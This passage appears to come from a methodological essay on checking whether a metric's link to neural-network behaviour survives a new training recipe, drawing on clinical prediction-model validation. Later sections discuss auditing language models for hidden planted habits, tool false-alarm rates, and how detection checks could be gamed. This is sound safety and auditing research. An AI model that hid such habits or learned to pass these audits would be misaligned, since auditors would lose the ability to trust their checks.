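If the diagram is complete, the metric's relation to behaviour stays the same under the new recipe. For example, a network with a metric value of 12 has the same chance of behaving well under either recipe, even if the new recipe rarely produces such networks. A second arrow, from the change of recipe directly to behaviour, removes this guarantee. So does a hidden cause that affects both the metric and behaviour, because networks with equal metric values may then differ in that cause.

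Pearl and Bareinboim give an example in which a treatment's effect depends on age, but researchers recorded only language skill, which is related to age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger than people in Los Angeles, then people with equal skill in the two cities will tend to differ in age, and so respond differently to the treatment. Similarly, if effective rank partly reflects how far training has moved a matrix from its random starting values, changing the batch size could alter the relationship between rank and performance.

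Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same data can fit two diagrams that call for different corrections, so their method relies on background knowledge of where the populations differ. This requirement is the hardest to meet for neural networks. A doctor may have good reason to think that a drug works the same way in two cities, but a new objective or dataset can affect every weight in a network, so there is rarely a good reason to leave out the arrow to behaviour. If every mechanism might differ, nothing learned from the old population transfers.

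### Training anchor models

The second step is therefore to train or obtain a few networks made with the new recipe, called *anchor models*, and measure both the metric and the behaviour of each. Their behaviour should differ by more than it would from a change of random seed alone, and their metric values should lie on both sides of the value for the model in question. Varying the learning rate or the amount of data is one way to get this spread.

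A few anchors can't settle much. With n anchors there are n! possible orders, and a useless metric is equally likely to produce any of them. Assuming that the researcher has fixed the expected direction in advance, the chances are:

| Anchors | Perfect order by chance | Perfect order, or one neighbouring pair swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 6 |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 24 |
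| 6 | 1 in 720 | 1 in 120 |

If someone tests ten useless, independent metrics on four anchors, the chance that at least one ranks all four correctly is about 35%. The size of the correlation is also very uncertain. For a Pearson correlation of 0.9 among five anchors, the standard 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

These odds apply only to separately trained networks. Five checkpoints from one run take less compute to produce, but if performance improves steadily during training, any number that also rises steadily, such as the number of training steps, will rank them perfectly by performance.

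Medical standards for testing a prediction formula require far larger samples than most AI researchers could afford. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat the common rule of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it as only a starting point. When they simulated repeated tests of a perfectly accurate formula, each on 100 patients, the estimated risk for patients with a predicted risk of 90% ranged from about 60% to 100%. They also calculated that a precise test of a formula for back pain would need 886 patients. Few people could train even 200 language models to check one metric, so anchors can reveal a serious failure but can't establish a precise threshold.

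### Checking the order before the threshold

The third step is to check whether the metric still ranks the anchors correctly, and then whether the old threshold still separates good models from bad ones. Medical statisticians call the first property *discrimination* and the second *calibration*. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 guidance papers. According to this guidance, poor discrimination is the worse problem, because researchers can often repair poor calibration by adjusting the formula.

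EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, became less accurate at estimating average risk, while its ability to rank patients by risk showed no systematic decline. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted an average risk of 5.6% when actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% when mortality was 2.8%.

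The following numbers are invented. Under the old recipes, accuracy in per cent was about 50 + 2 × metric. A user who needs 70% accuracy therefore accepts models with a metric of at least 10. The model in question scores 17, and the user trains five anchors with the new recipe. The last two columns show two possible outcomes:

| Anchor | Metric | Accuracy if only the scale has moved | Accuracy if the order has failed |
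|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 61% | 69% |
| B | 16 | 66% | 77% |
| C | 18 | 69% | 61% |
| D | 20 | 74% | 74% |
| E | 22 | 77% | 66% |

In the first outcome, the metric ranks all five anchors correctly, but the old threshold accepts all of them even though three fall short of 70%. The old formula overestimates each anchor's accuracy by 16 or 17 points. Subtracting the average error, 16.6 points, gives 33.4 + 2 × metric, which reaches 70% at a metric of 18.3. The predicted accuracy of the model in question is then 67.4%, so the user should reject it or test it directly. The new threshold is approximate, because any value between 18 and 20 would separate these anchors equally well.

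The second outcome has the same five accuracies in a different order. The average error is still 16.6 points, so the same correction gives a threshold of 18.3. But this threshold is now useless, because one of the two anchors above it reaches 70% and so does one of the three below. Someone who refitted the threshold without checking the order would miss this.

#### How much to refit

The mildest correction is to change only the constant, as here. The next mildest is to change the slope too. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a formula for predicting the risk of heart disease whose slope was 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme. Leaving aside a separate error in the average, a predicted risk of 90% should have been about 80%, and one of 10% about 20%. The researchers improved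 the formula by re-estimating all its coefficients, which they could do because they had thousands of patients.

Refitting more than one or two numbers with only five anchors is unwise. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023) warns that simple corrections are difficult when individual predictors have different effects in the new setting. In a combination of metrics, this would happen if one metric still worked and another had reversed, and a few anchors are too little data to re-estimate each metric's effect. The researcher also needs to test any new threshold on networks not used to set it.

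Metrics that score each answer instead of the whole network provide more data. For example, *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) scores each answer by how much five attention heads draw on the partial products that a language model has written out while multiplying. The researchers chose the heads and the threshold on the original model, using a separate corruption test, and applied them unchanged to later versions with further training. This keeps the scores comparable, but training could have moved the computation to other heads. Repeating the corruption test on several hundred answers from each version would show whether the threshold still held, without training any new models.

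### When to expect the order or the scale to hold

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) qualifies the advice to check the order first. If a formula predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol, a different mix of patients should not affect calibration but can change discrimination, because similar patients are harder to rank. If a formula infers a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms, discrimination should hold but calibration can change.

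A tool for detecting a hidden habit in a language model works like a diagnostic test, because the habit produces the signal. Suppose a tool flags 80% of models that have a habit and 10% of those that don't (these numbers are again invented). In a benchmark where half the models have the habit, 89% of flagged models have it. Among released models, if only 2% have the habit, just 14% of flagged models have it, even though the tool flags models with and without the habit at the same rates as before. A threshold set on model organisms can therefore produce mostly false alarms where the habit is rarer.

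If a metric instead measures a cause of good performance, a weak ranking may only mean that the anchors are too similar. Van Amsterdam also points out that unchanged discrimination and calibration are less reassuring than they seem, since the new setting may hardly have differed from the old one.

This framework assumes that only the mix of cases changes, while the mechanism linking cause and effect stays the same. When a third factor causes both the predictor and the outcome, neither property has to hold. A neural network's training recipe is often such a factor, so anchors have to test both properties. Van Amsterdam found that discrimination varied more for medical formulas that predict future outcomes than for diagnostic ones, as the theory implies, but only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnosis.

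### One large model with an undisclosed recipe

An auditor who has one large model and no comparable ones can rarely train full-sized anchors, because they would cost roughly as much as the model itself. If the developer discloses the recipe, the auditor can afford to train smaller anchors, but these differ from the model in scale as well as recipe.

Suppose the metric's threshold is 10 for small networks trained by the old recipes, 18 for small networks trained by the new one, and 25 for large networks trained by the old recipes. If the new recipe adds 8 to the threshold at every size, the large model needs 33. If it multiplies the threshold by 1.8, the model needs 45. Anchors of one small size can't show which is right. Anchors of several sizes could reveal a trend, but applying it to the large model would still require extrapolation. The relation may also change with size, as the link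 between effective rank and loss seemed to in Kulkarni and colleagues' models.

#### Planting a known behaviour

An auditor who can fine-tune the model can also plant a known habit in a copy and check whether the tool finds it. The copy has the same architecture, size and pretraining, so it is a better reference point than a small network. But the tool may detect signs of the fine-tuning instead of the habit.

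*How to train your model organism* proposes checks for this. Besides showing the habit when it should and not otherwise, the altered model should keep its general knowledge and conversational ability. Its written reasoning should also be hard to tell apart from the original's, and its activations on unrelated text shouldn't reveal the habit. To meet these standards, the researchers average the altered weights with the original ones:

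$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{altered}}$$

For a medical model with a planted age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before. Lowering q further, towards the original weights, restored most of the lost medical accuracy, but at 0.6 and below the bias became too rare to meet the researchers' standard. They have only correlational evidence that these checks matter, and they warn that developers could learn to pass them without making their models more realistic.

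*Would this change your answer?* suggests a useful way to score such a test. It measures how much better an AI agent predicts a model's behaviour with a tool than without it. By this measure, a tool that finds a planted habit adds little if ordinary conversation reveals the habit just as well.

#### Carrying a tool over from another model

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transfer interpretability tools between language models without anchors. They take a tool built for one model, such as a direction in its activations that controls refusals, and apply it to another using a map between the two models' activations. Fitting the map takes only a few unlabelled prompts. They tested 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, including pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They also derived a score, which needs no labels, for how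 well the prompts cover the relevant data. The score correlated with transfer success across more than 16,000 runs.

This would help an auditor who has access to the new model's activations but no labelled examples. However, it transfers a direction or a probe, not the evidence for a numerical threshold. It also requires a source model in which someone has already found the relevant feature, and an auditor looking for an unfamiliar behaviour may not have one.

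### If no one can make anchors

When none of these options is available, the fourth step is to use the metric's value only to describe the network, not to predict how well it will perform. For example, an auditor can report that a model's effective rank is 40% of its width, alongside the values for earlier models.

The decision should then depend on direct tests of behaviour, using data as close as possible to the intended use. To look for hidden habits, testers can vary the prompts and read the model's written reasoning. Among the 163 medical models in *How to train your model organism*, those that mentioned their bias more often in their reasoning were easier for an agent to audit through conversation alone (a correlation of 0.79). Interpretability tools further helped the agent find the racial bias, but one of them, which steers a model towards honesty, made the agent worse at finding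 the age bias.

A tool can still suggest what to test. If its output contains words about submarines, the auditor can ask the model about military matters. An output with nothing unusual offers little reassurance, because no one knows how often the tool misses habits in models trained this way.

### What to report about a metric

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for guidelines developed through continuous collaborative reviewing. Medicine already has a checklist that could serve as a model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, ask researchers to justify their sample size, describe differences between the development and test data, show how performance varies between groups such as hospitals, and report any recalibration. Adapted to a metric, the list would include:

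- the exact definition, including the layer, the input data and any normalisation
- the recipes covered, with the number of separate recipes as well as the number of networks
- the correlation with behaviour within each recipe and across recipes, and how much it varies from one recipe to another
- the performance of simple baselines, such as the recipe alone or accuracy on held-out data
- the source of any threshold, and the anchors used to check or refit it
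- every known failure, with the change of recipe that caused it
- the parts of the new model's recipe that are untested or unknown
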